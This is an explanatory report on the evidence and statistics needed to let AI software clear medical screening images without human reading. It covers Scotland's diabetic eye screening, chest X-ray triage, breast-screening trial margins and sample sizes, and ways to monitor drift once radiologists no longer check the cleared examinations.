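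None of the 37 had proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form, and the software flagged all 193 patients who did. Most of the 37 had signs of disease near the centre of the retina. In an earlier Scottish study, 13.2% of patients with such signs went on to have laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 patients who should have gone to an ophthalmologist would have needed laser treatment.

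Fleming and colleagues did not look for disease that the human graders had missed. Scotland was deciding whether to remove the graders, which could only lose disease that they would have found, so this limitation mattered less. The smaller Grampian study complemented this work by using a separate reference standard to show how much disease the graders themselves missed.

The audit's conclusions also depended on how soon patients would return. About one in ten of those cleared had mild retinopathy, but this made no difference at the time because patients with mild disease and those with none both came back after 12 months. Under the current rules in *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), patients with two clear results in a row wait 24 months and those with mild disease still wait 12, so missing mild disease twice could now double a patient's wait. A safety study's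 conclusions may not hold if the programme later lengthens the screening interval.

### How Scotland checks the software now

The software entered routine use in 2011 according to the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC, 2021), or 2012 according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). WHO reports that the software clears about 40% of patients. The programme checks the software's results continuously, and twice a year also gives it the same test of up to 100 images that human graders take. Olson (2013) describes the first two rounds of that test, which used the most senior graders' answers as the standard.

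Testing the software alongside staff is a sensible way to detect a serious fault, such as a bad update. But 100 images are far too few to show whether errors that affect 30 in 10,000 cleared patients have become twice as common. Detecting such an increase depends on the continuous checks, and WHO does not say how many cleared images people re-read.

Automatic enrolment and repeat screening are further safeguards in Scotland. *Rates of referable eye disease* reports that the national diabetes register covers more than 99% of people with diagnosed diabetes and automatically enrols those aged 12 or over for screening. Most patients whom the software wrongly clears will therefore have another photograph in a year or two. But about 14% of people do not respond to invitations over a two-year period, so repeat screening does not protect everyone.

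Patients may not realise that software can decide their result. The current standards, Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), tell them that trained staff have reviewed their results, although some results come from photographs that no person has graded.

A programme's archive also becomes a poorer test for replacement software once people stop reading the images that the current software clears. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested a newer AI on images from 2006 to 2016. It detected 98.5% of disease serious enough for referral and would have left only 44% of examinations for human graders. For the later years, though, the official result for many patients presumably came from the old software. Any disease the old software had missed would count as absent,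 so a new AI that detected it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

UK NSC's *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening* says that in 2021, despite Scotland's experience, the committee wanted more research before introducing automated grading in the rest of the UK. Researchers later compared eight AI systems on more than 200,000 past NHS screening visits. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports that one manufacturer's system had a high sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy, about 97%, but still missed about 3% of the patients who most need treatment.

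### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear safely because an abnormal image can mean many things, from an old scar to lung cancer. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal images from abnormal ones. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%) and pooled specificity was 94.8% (53.0% to 99.7%). The interval for specificity is so wide that the average is a poor guide to specificity at any particular hospital.

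In the 12 datasets reviewed by Vasilev and colleagues, AI cleared an average of 42.3% of images, with a range from 15.0% to 99.8%. A hospital should not use that average to predict its savings. Vasilev and colleagues call it a weighted average, but it is a simple mean. Weighting the datasets by size gives 77%, because two of the studies had more than a million images each. The 28% listed for a Danish study is also wrong. It is the share of normal images that the AI cleared, while the review's own counts show that the AI cleared 8.5% of all images.

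The three largest studies also show why a low rate of missed disease among cleared images can be misleading. The table uses the counts in the review.

| Setting | Images | Abnormal | Cleared by AI | Abnormal images missed | Missed per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 8 |
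| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 10 |

The last column is almost the same in all three, even though the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal images and the Moscow system missed hardly any. When disease is rare, even a poor AI leaves few cases among the images it clears. Breast cancer is rare too, so a programme also needs to know what share of all detectable cancers the AI clears. In PRAIM the AI cleared under 2% of the cancers found, and in Córdoba it cleared 5.6%.

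According to the review, the AI in the Moscow study flagged 260,058 images without a single false alarm. That looks too good, and it suggests that the reference standard was not independent of the software. Several of the reviewers also worked on that study. The reviewers conclude that AI is ready to clear chest X-rays in practice, even though they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and judge five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias.

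Moscow introduced AI through a large citywide experiment. An earlier study of 209,497 screening X-rays compared the AI's rate of missed disease with that of radiologists, which implies that radiologists were still reading at that stage. Vasilev and colleagues name commercial software from Oxipit, Lunit and Qure.ai among the few products studied prospectively, but found no large studies of national health systems adopting them for autonomous triage. The review therefore can't establish whether ChestLink, Oxipit's product for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, was used under supervision before it was used autonomously.

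The review also proposes a safeguard in which two independent AI systems read each image and any doubt is resolved in the patient's favour. In the Moscow calculations, adding the second AI would reduce the estimated saving only from 43.7% to 40.4%. Vasilev and colleagues expect the safeguard to eliminate clinically significant errors, but both systems can miss the same faint sign, and neither can detect disease that the image does not show.

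### What carries over to breast screening

Under 1% of screened women have cancer, according to Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who co-leads EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening (unwire.hk, *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核*, 2026). This rarity is one of several differences that affect how well monitoring can work.

| | Diabetic eye disease | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
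| How common it is | About 7% of Scottish patients needed referral or a six-month check | 0.3% to 45% of images abnormal in the largest studies | Under 1% of women screened |
| When a miss comes to light | Possibly at the next photograph, before symptoms | Days to years, depending on the disease | Between screens, at the next screen or later |
| Harm from a miss | Usually delayed care, occasionally lost sight | From none to delayed treatment of cancer or tuberculosis | Delayed treatment, sometimes death |
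| Next examination | After 12 or 24 months if clear | Often none planned | After two years in most of Europe, three in the UK |
| Reference standard | Better photographs and a retinal scan, possible for everyone on the same day | Usually radiologists' reports | Biopsy for some recalled women, follow-up for the rest |

Breast screening can't tolerate missed disease the way Scotland's eye screening does. Retinopathy usually develops in stages, so software can be set to clear only eyes without even the earliest visible sign, and a patient it wrongly clears will often be photographed again before losing any sight. A breast tumour, however, can be invisible at one screen and cause a lump before the next. The American method is also hard to copy, because doctors can't take biopsies from thousands of women with normal mammograms, and scanning them all with magnetic resonance imaging would be very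 expensive and find only a few cancers.

Scotland's way of testing the software is more useful. A breast programme can run AI on consecutive examinations that radiologists have read without it, and have specialists review every cancer or recall among those the AI would clear. It should count women whose images the AI can't read, send those images to a radiologist, and repeat the test at sites with different equipment. The last step was necessary in Scotland, where dirt and faulty sensors affected eight of the ten cameras in the audit. This may explain why the software cleared a smaller share of patients in the audit than in Grampian.

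EDITH could provide an audit of this kind on a much larger scale. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, and a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. In one group, AI will reportedly rate the mammograms before specialists read them, and in the other it will check them afterwards. Specialists in the second group would not be influenced by the AI, so their readings could show how many cancers they find on mammograms it would have cleared.

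## How many examinations and how many years would it take to show that autonomy is safe?

Breast screening trials have to be very large, as EDITH is with 700,000 women, because breast cancer is rare among screened women. A trial with separate groups needs about half a million women and about five years to show that a new way of reading is not much worse than the old one. A paired audit of the examinations that AI would clear needs roughly a tenth as many women, though it answers a narrower question. Both sample sizes depend on how much worse the new way is allowed to be.

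### Choosing the margin

No trial can prove that two ways of reading are exactly equal. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that a non-inferiority trial tests whether the new option is "not unacceptably worse" than the old. The trial's researchers decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and the new option passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two stays within that margin.

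AI can pass a non-inferiority test even when it clearly finds fewer cancers. Suppose screening detects 6,000 cancers in a million women without AI and 5,700 in another million with AI. The ratio is 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.99). The AI passes with a 10% margin because the whole interval is above 0.90, even though it is also entirely below 1.

Percentages also make margins hard to compare, so the table converts four margins into cancers per 100,000 women. The last comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's own system.

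| Study | Margin | Loss allowed per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC (Córdoba) | 5% fewer cancers detected | 32 cancers |
| MASAI | 20% more interval cancers | 35 interval cancers |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 15% fewer cancers detected | 67 cancers |
| Google's NHS study | Sensitivity 5 percentage points lower | 86 cancers |

Two of these margins are "5%", but Google's allows nearly three times the loss of the other. Google's margin is an absolute 5 percentage points of sensitivity, and the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round. The first readers' sensitivity was only 43.7% by that count, so 5 points is about 11% of the cancers they found. Kelly and colleagues call the margin stringent compared with earlier breast screening studies.

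Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so MASAI's margin would allow about 88 additional interval cancers a year there. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable in exchange for nearly halving the reading. Lång and colleagues accepted the trade, which saves radiologists time but puts the risk on the women screened. Schumi and Wittes suggest asking patients and clinicians how much benefit they would give up, but warn that regulators may want a more formal justification.

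*What differences are detected by superiority trials* notes that there is no objective method for finding the smallest difference that matters, and that researchers often start with a small difference and enlarge it until the trial is affordable. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* cites a survey in which only 44% of respondents followed guidelines on choosing non-inferiority margins.

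Carelessness also makes a trial easier to pass, because if staff mix up the groups, the groups become more alike and a real loss is harder to see. MASAI had little of this problem. Fewer than 400 of its nearly 106,000 women had a different kind of reading from the one assigned (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

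### The sample-size calculation

The usual approximation for the number of women in each group is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate in both groups and d is the margin, written as a difference in rates. Setting z_α to 1.96 means that a system that is worse by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives a system that is exactly as good an 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power. With these values, the formula makes the margin 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups.

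For a detection rate of 6 per 1,000 (p = 0.006) and a 10% margin (d = 0.0006), n is 7.85 × 2 × 0.006 × 0.994 / 0.0006², or about 260,000 women per group. For interval cancers at 1.76 per 1,000 and a 20% margin (d = 0.000352), n is about 223,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of women needed.

| Margin | Detected cancers lost per 100,000 | Women per group | Additional interval cancers per 100,000 | Women per group |
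|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 65,000 | 35 | 223,000 |
| 10% | 60 | 260,000 | 18 | 890,000 |
| 5% | 30 | 1,040,000 | 9 | 3,560,000 |

These numbers assume that the two options are equally good, which is the convention described in *Superiority and non-inferiority*. If the new option is better, the trial can be smaller, because the expected result lies further from the margin. With a true 10% gain in detection, 68,000 women per group would be enough to rule out a 10% loss.

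The MASAI team calculated, using a different test, that 100,000 women in total would give at least 80% power. By the formula above, 50,000 women per group gives that power only if AI prevents about one interval cancer in five. If AI made no difference, the trial would have had about a one in four chance of passing. MASAI did pass, but two more interval cancers in the AI group would have taken the confidence interval beyond the margin.

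Letting AI clear examinations without a doctor can only reduce the number of cancers detected, so a trial of autonomous triage can't be made smaller by assuming a benefit. If clearing actually loses 2% of detected cancers, a trial needs about 400,000 women per group to rule out a 10% loss. A trial that combined clearing with AI support for the remaining readings could be much smaller, but the gain from the support could hide the loss from the clearing, as it did in Córdoba.

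### What paired data can save

In a paired audit like Scotland's, researchers measure the share of radiologist-detected cancers that the AI would have cleared. Suppose the true share is 2% and the programme wants to rule out a share of 5% or more. About 330 detected cancers would give 80% power, and a programme that finds 6 per 1,000 would reach that number after screening about 55,000 women. Answering the same question by comparing separate groups would take about 2.9 million women in each, because the number of women with cancer varies so much by chance between groups.

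MASAI may soon provide such data. Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the same AI on the control group's examinations, in which radiologists found 262 cancers without AI. If the AI scored 5 of those cancers as low risk, the estimated loss would be 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 4.4%.

This kind of study is the best way to set a clearing threshold. Like AITIC, though, it can't show how long diagnoses would be delayed or how radiologists would behave once nobody checked the examinations the AI cleared. Answering those questions still requires separate groups.

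### No missed cancers in 30,000

Small studies sometimes report that the AI missed no cancers. The "rule of three" estimates how high the true miss rate could still be. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no missed cancers in n cleared examinations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the exact upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n. With no missed cancers in 30,000 cleared examinations, the miss rate is therefore unlikely to exceed 0.1 per 1,000. If Norway cleared 60% of its examinations, a miss rate at that limit would still mean 15 missed cancers a year.

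The rule works only if someone has looked properly for the missed cancers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" claim to ask how thorough the search was, how many people it covered and for how long. If follow-up finds only half of the cancers, the limit doubles to 0.2 per 1,000.

At the thresholds that would save the most work, full follow-up can be expected to find some cancers among the examinations the AI clears. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations. The older version, the one used in MASAI, gave 80,136 of them low scores (1 to 7). Radiologists had found 32 cancers in that group, and another 61 appeared later as interval cancers. At those rates, 30,000 cleared examinations would contain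 about 35 cancers, 12 of which radiologists would have found. If a study reports none, its follow-up was probably too short or its threshold much stricter.

### Waiting for interval cancers

MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. It followed them for two years, until December 2024, and the team allowed another six months for cancers to reach the registry. The results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the start. The trial was about a quarter of the size that the formula gives if there is no true difference. Enrolling 445,000 women would take almost two years even if every woman screened in Norway took part, and the same wait for results would follow.

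A longer screening interval produces more interval cancers, so a trial can be smaller, but its results take longer. In the British data that Kelly and colleagues used, where women attend every three years, the interval cancer rate was 2.9 per 1,000. At that rate, a trial with a 20% margin would require about 135,000 women per group instead of 223,000. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up because appointments often slip, and they had to add known interval cancers to the sample because local records can be incomplete. In EDITH, which will enrol women over three years, the last interval cancers will not appear until about six years after the start.

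Software changes faster than an interval cancer trial can be completed. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, the month the trial's two-year follow-up ended. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes another product, which its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of monitoring. If every version needed a new interval cancer trial, no current version would ever have adequate evidence.

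### Can a new version inherit the evidence?

Larsen and colleagues show how to compare two versions of an AI without another trial. They ran both on the same images, with known outcomes. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. The improvement matters even more for clearing examinations. Each version gave low scores to about 80,000 examinations, which included 32 radiologist-detected cancers for the old version and 10 for the new one.

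The averages don't show that the new version did worse for some women. Eleven detected cancers lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. The new version was also no better at scoring the 200 interval cancers. It raised 23 to the top score, lowered 24 from it, and gave low scores to 67, compared with 61 before.

The evidence for letting AI clear examinations could reasonably apply to a new version if that version passes a paired test like this one, clears a similar share of examinations, and misses no more cancers than the old version. This evidence is easier to carry over than the evidence for AI-supported reading, because no radiologist reacts to the AI's marks on a cleared examination. MASAI's gain in detection depended partly on how radiologists responded to the marks, and a new version may mark examinations differently.

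Each new version should also be compared with double reading, not just with the previous version. Schumi and Wittes describe "technocreep", in which each new device is slightly worse than the last but still within the allowed margin. If three updates each lost 5% of the cancers that the previous version detected, together they would lose 14%. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* presents repeated tests on the PERFORMS images as a practical alternative to clinical trials. These tests would catch a serious fault, but the images are difficult cases, so they can't test how safely the AI clears examinations without a doctor.

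An AI can perform differently when the images change, even if the AI itself does not. DeVries, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, examined 55,916 Scottish screening examinations from before and after an upgrade to the mammography machines' software. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards, while the human readers' recall rates barely changed. The AI needed a separate operating point for each version of the machines' software.

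That upgrade raised the AI's scores, and a programme would notice the sharp rise in recalls within weeks. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous with autonomous triage, because cancers would fall below the clearing threshold and the main visible sign would be a lower workload. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 British machines and found differences in image processing, dose and software versions, but did not measure their effect on AI. Evidence for clearing therefore applies to a particular combination of AI version, threshold and image type, and a change in any of them calls for at least a paired check.

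### Small groups within large totals

Even a large study can provide little evidence about some groups of women. Kelly and colleagues analysed 115,973 women, of whom 1,132 had mixed ethnicity and only 21 of those had cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. The confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference, so the AI failed the non-inferiority test for this group. It also failed for women from the most deprived areas because the confidence interval was so wide, although its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's. Neither failure shows that the AI is worse for these women, and passing the test in the other groups does not prove that it is equally good for everyone.

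Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure the difference to within 5 points. Those two figures are consistent only if the cancer count also includes interval cancers and cancers from the next round. At the study's rate of screen-detected cancers, finding 150 to 200 would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up 1% of the sample, so reaching even the lower estimate of 10,000 examinations for that group would require a study of about a million women.

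*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If AI cleared 60% of those 1,132 women and missed no cancers, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 44 per 10,000, about 26 times the rate in PRAIM. The AI could therefore perform far worse for this group, and the data might not show it.

Other groups have gaps of their own:

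- **Ethnicity:** MASAI did not collect it, and British screening records are often incomplete.
- **Age:** Kelly and colleagues studied women aged 50 to 70, so their results say little about the younger and older women whom some programmes are starting to invite.
- **Breast density:** Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in MASAI, sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. This is encouraging for AI-supported reading, but a radiologist read every one of those examinations.
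- **Scanner:** MASAI used one make of machine and Larsen and colleagues another. In the British data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one.

Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* proposes a method for conditions and subgroups too uncommon for a full-size trial. Bayesian methods can combine sparse data with earlier evidence, but if that evidence comes mostly from other women, the analysis largely assumes that the small group's results resemble theirs, which is what it is supposed to test.

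### What is fair to women without enough evidence?

Fairness can't require proof of safety for every group, because some groups will always be too small to provide it. But a programme that already has human readers can keep them for women whose examinations differ from those in the evidence, such as women with implants, women outside the tested ages and women screened on an untested machine. This saves less work and denies those women any reduction in false alarms, but it does not expose them to an unmeasured risk.

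Ethnicity is harder to account for because records are incomplete and many women would object to having their mammograms read differently because of their ethnicity. It would be better to collect archived examinations from several countries, before the AI starts clearing examinations, until the smaller groups have enough cancers for a paired test. If a group is still too small, a stricter threshold for everyone would reduce the risk without treating any group differently. The programme should also publish the uncertainty for each group, since an overall average can hide it.

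Programmes also have to decide which measure of missed cancers to equalise between groups. Suppose radiologists detect 4 cancers per 1,000 younger women and 8 per 1,000 older women, and the AI clears 2% of those cancers in both groups. A woman with a detectable cancer has the same chance of being wrongly cleared at either age, but the programme misses 0.8 cancers per 10,000 younger women and 1.6 per 10,000 older women. To equalise the number missed per 10,000, the AI would have to be more accurate for older women or clear fewer of them. The share of detectable cancers cleared is the better measure of whether the software works equally well for both groups, while the number missed per 10,000 shows where additional human reading would prevent the most harm.

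## How can AI be monitored once no one re-reads its decisions?

When radiologists read every examination, they also check the AI in the course of their normal work. If they recall a woman whose mammogram the AI scored as normal and she turns out to have cancer, the hospital learns of the AI's error within weeks. Autonomous triage ends this check for the examinations the AI clears, because no radiologist reads them.

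Five radiology societies acknowledge in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals can't measure sensitivity or specificity in real time. They suggest comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report, but a mammogram cleared by AI alone has no such report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals also lose their discrepancy audits, which look for errors by comparing reports. They expect incident reports to be a poor replacement, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

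### The signals that remain

A programme can still watch the images going into the software, the scores coming out, and the cancers that come to light later.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine model, software version and image settings | The same day | Whether a change affects the AI |
| Distribution of AI scores | Days | Low scores given to the wrong women |
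| Share of examinations cleared | Days to weeks | The same, because cancers are too few to change the share |
| Recall rate | Weeks | Every cancer among the cleared examinations |
| Cancer detection rate | Months to years | Small losses, and losses that gains elsewhere offset |
| Interval cancers | Two years or more | Missed cancers that surface only at the next screen |

Changes to the machines are the easiest to detect. Each digital mammogram file has a header that records which machine took the image and with what settings, so a screening programme can detect an upgrade from the first image taken after it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* used these headers to compare machines across Britain. The radiology societies suggest that a hospital record the normal characteristics of its images when it accepts an AI product, and consider re-testing the product when they change.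 The header can't show whether a change affects the AI's performance; that requires a re-test.

A stable share of cleared examinations is evidence that the threshold still suits the images, but it doesn't show that the AI is still finding cancers. A general shift in scores changes the share quickly. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, or about 400 a week, and whose AI clears 60% of them, chance alone moves the weekly share by about 2.5 percentage points, so a jump to 70% would stand out within a week or two. But only about 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening would find. If the AI began to clear every woman with such a cancer, the share would rise to at most 60.6%, which nobody would notice.

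Wrongly clearing an examination cannot raise the recall rate, because that rate includes only women whose examinations a radiologist has read. Cancers that the AI clears lower the detection rate, but finding more cancers in the other examinations can hide this fall, as AI-supported reading did in Córdoba.

### Drift in Google's NHS study

Drift is a change in a system's performance as equipment, population or practice changes. Google's NHS study is a good example because the software had just done well in a large test. In that test, which used past screening examinations from 115,973 women, the AI had a higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI in silent mode at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services in the winter of 2023–24.

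They had chosen each service's threshold using older images, mostly from around 2016. After about two weeks the AI was flagging far more women than expected, so they raised the threshold. The table gives the share of women that the AI and the first reader would each have recalled.

| | AI | First reader | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
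| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

The team did not yet know which women had cancer, so it used recall as a proxy. It wanted the AI's recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual level. The team had set the new threshold with data from the same sites a few weeks earlier, but it just met the recall target at one service and missed it by a wide margin at the other.

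Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer mammography machines, human readers who now raised fewer false alarms, and a different mix of women. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC, which measures this ability across all thresholds, was 0.98 for both the old and the new images when the team judged them by the same standard. Changing the threshold was therefore a reasonable remedy.

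Both steps of this diagnosis depended on human readers. Radiologists were reading the same women's mammograms, so the team could see that the AI's assessments had diverged from theirs and that suspicious images had not become more common overall. The radiologists' recalls also led to the 73 cancer diagnoses that showed the AI could still rank examinations well. A programme using autonomous triage could reset its threshold to restore the usual share of cleared examinations, but it would not know how many cancers fell below the new threshold.

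The results also varied greatly from week to week. The two services together found about nine cancers a week, and at that average, chance alone can easily produce a week with four or a week with fourteen. Kelly and colleagues conclude that eight weeks was too short to judge whether the AI was stable. There was also too little data to check whether it worked equally well for different groups of women.

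### A machine whose images get low scores

In London the AI's scores drifted upwards, which is the safer direction for autonomous triage. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found lower scores, the dangerous direction, on one type of machine in Switzerland. They ran ProFound AI, made by the American company iCAD, on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips.

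With a single threshold for all three machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two. The threshold was probably higher than a cautious programme would use for clearing examinations, so these counts don't predict how many cancers autonomous triage would miss. But a shift this large could also push cancers below a lower threshold.

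A programme that broke down the scores by machine would notice the problem almost immediately. One that looked only at the overall figures might miss it, and someone comparing the 5.0% with radiologists' recall rates could mistake the Philips result for the best of the three. One of the Swiss sites changed its machine during the study, so the problem could appear suddenly. The detection rate would be a much weaker warning. Blum and colleagues calculated that it would have fallen from 5.7 to 4.0 per 1,000 on the Philips machine, a difference that was not statistically significant.

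Even with a threshold chosen specifically for the Philips machine, the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need to be excluded from AI use. If an automatic system responded to low scores by lowering the threshold, such a machine's figures would look normal again while the AI continued to miss cancers.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes using control charts, a tool from factory quality control, to decide how large a change should cause alarm. A control chart plots a measure over time, with upper and lower limits that mark its normal range. Points within the limits are probably ordinary fluctuation, called common-cause variation. A point outside them suggests special-cause variation, such as a software fault, and the hospital should investigate.

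A common choice is to set the limits three standard deviations from the average, so that about one point in 370 falls outside them by chance alone. For the site that clears 60% of 400 women a week, the limits would be about 53% and 67%. In practice the limits might have to be wider, because the mix of women also changes from week to week.

The same chart hardly works for cancers. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 expects 120 a year, or 10 a month. The monthly standard deviation is about 3.2 and the lower limit is 0.5, so only a month with no cancers at all would set off the alarm. Over a full year the standard deviation is about 11, so a 20% fall, or 24 cancers, is only 2.2 standard deviations. If the site investigated whenever the year's total was at least two standard deviations below average, it would still miss a 20% fall about four times in ten. The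 site in this example is a realistic size, since sites in PRAIM averaged roughly 23,000 women a year.

The AI would also have to wrongly clear cancers very often to reduce detection by 20%. If the share of detectable cancers that it clears rose from 2% to 6%, the site would find about five fewer cancers a year. That loss would take about 25 years to reach 2.2 standard deviations at one site, and about two years if all of Norway used the same system. Pooling data across sites reveals small losses sooner but can hide a serious fault at a single site, so a programme needs both local and national charts.

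A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of slow data by adding up small shortfalls. Suppose the site wants to know if its average has fallen from 10 cancers a month to 8. Each month it subtracts the number of cancers found from 9, which is midway between the two, and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it goes below zero. If the site finds 10, 7, 8 and 6 cancers over four months, the total goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 6. No single month looks alarming, but the total is rising. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM because methods that compare one period with another are less effective at detecting small, gradual changes.

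A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. If the site investigates when the total reaches 10, a false alarm occurs about once every four to five years, and a real 20% fall takes about nine months to detect. Screening would have missed about 18 cancers by then. If the site waits for a total of 15, false alarms occur about once in 15 years, but detection takes about 14 months.

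The method is much faster when applied to AI scores, because every examination has one. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study with chest X-rays, used it to warn when the AI was reporting more or fewer abnormalities than expected. The researchers adjusted the expected number for patients' age and sex, so that a change in either would not set off the alarm, but they accept that this may not account for every difference between patients. In breast screening, the adjustment should at least include whether a woman is attending for the first time, because first screens lead to more recalls.

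Monitoring more signals also produces more false alarms. A site that checks five independent signals each week, with limits of three standard deviations, can expect a false alarm about every 18 months. Twelve such sites would have about eight a year in total. If every false alarm returned a site to full radiologist reading, patients would be safe, but staff would become frustrated, and their easiest response would be to widen the limits.

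### Re-reading a sample of the cleared examinations

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the images that AI has reported as normal. This would restore the missing comparison, but only for a few women. Suppose a programme clears 60,000 examinations a year, and radiologists would have found cancer in 0.3 per 1,000 of them, or 18 in total. That rate is higher than in PRAIM or MASAI and lower than in the Norwegian comparison of two software versions. If radiologists re-read 5% of the cleared examinations, or 3,000, the sample would contain about one cancer a year, with a 41% chance of containing none in any given year.

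If radiologists re-read 5% of the examinations the AI clears and find no cancers, they have almost no evidence that the AI is missing few. Even if the AI began to miss three times as many cancers, the 5% sample would contain at most one missed cancer about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in missed cancers within a year, radiologists would have to re-read about 27,000 examinations, nearly half of those the AI clears.

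A small random audit is still worthwhile because it can reveal a complete failure. If a fault caused the software to clear examinations at random, the 3,000 examinations would contain about 18 cancers instead of one. Reading them would take a radiologist about 21 hours at the Norwegian median of 25 seconds each. The programme should mix them into ordinary worklists without saying that the AI has cleared them, because radiologists who knew this might expect to find nothing. It must also give further tests to any woman whose audited examination looks suspicious. Nash and colleagues add that seeing some normal images would help trainees learn what normal looks like and help radiologists remember it.

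### Getting more information from each reading

Programmes can also look for missed cancers where they are more likely to be, or use information other than a radiologist's second look.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A fair estimate of the rate of missed cancers | Very few cancers in an affordable sample |
| Targeted audit | More cancers for the same number of readings | Overlooks cancers with very low scores |
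| Second AI | A check on every cleared examination | Overlooks cancers that both systems score as normal |
| Randomly retained human reading | A continuing comparison with ordinary double reading | Gives up some of the saving in work |
| Cancer-registry linkage | Cancers that every reader missed | Results arrive years later |

A targeted audit concentrates on cleared examinations that scored just below the threshold, or on those from a new machine. In Norway's archive, clearing 70% of examinations would have missed 107 of the detected cancers, and 86 of those had scores in the top two-sevenths of the cleared group. If the same pattern held here, 3,000 readings from that range would contain two or three cancers, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. But if a machine fault gives cancers very low scores, an audit of examinations near the threshold would miss them. A programme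 can avoid this by randomly sampling some examinations from every score range and allowing for the different sampling rates when it estimates the total number of missed cancers.

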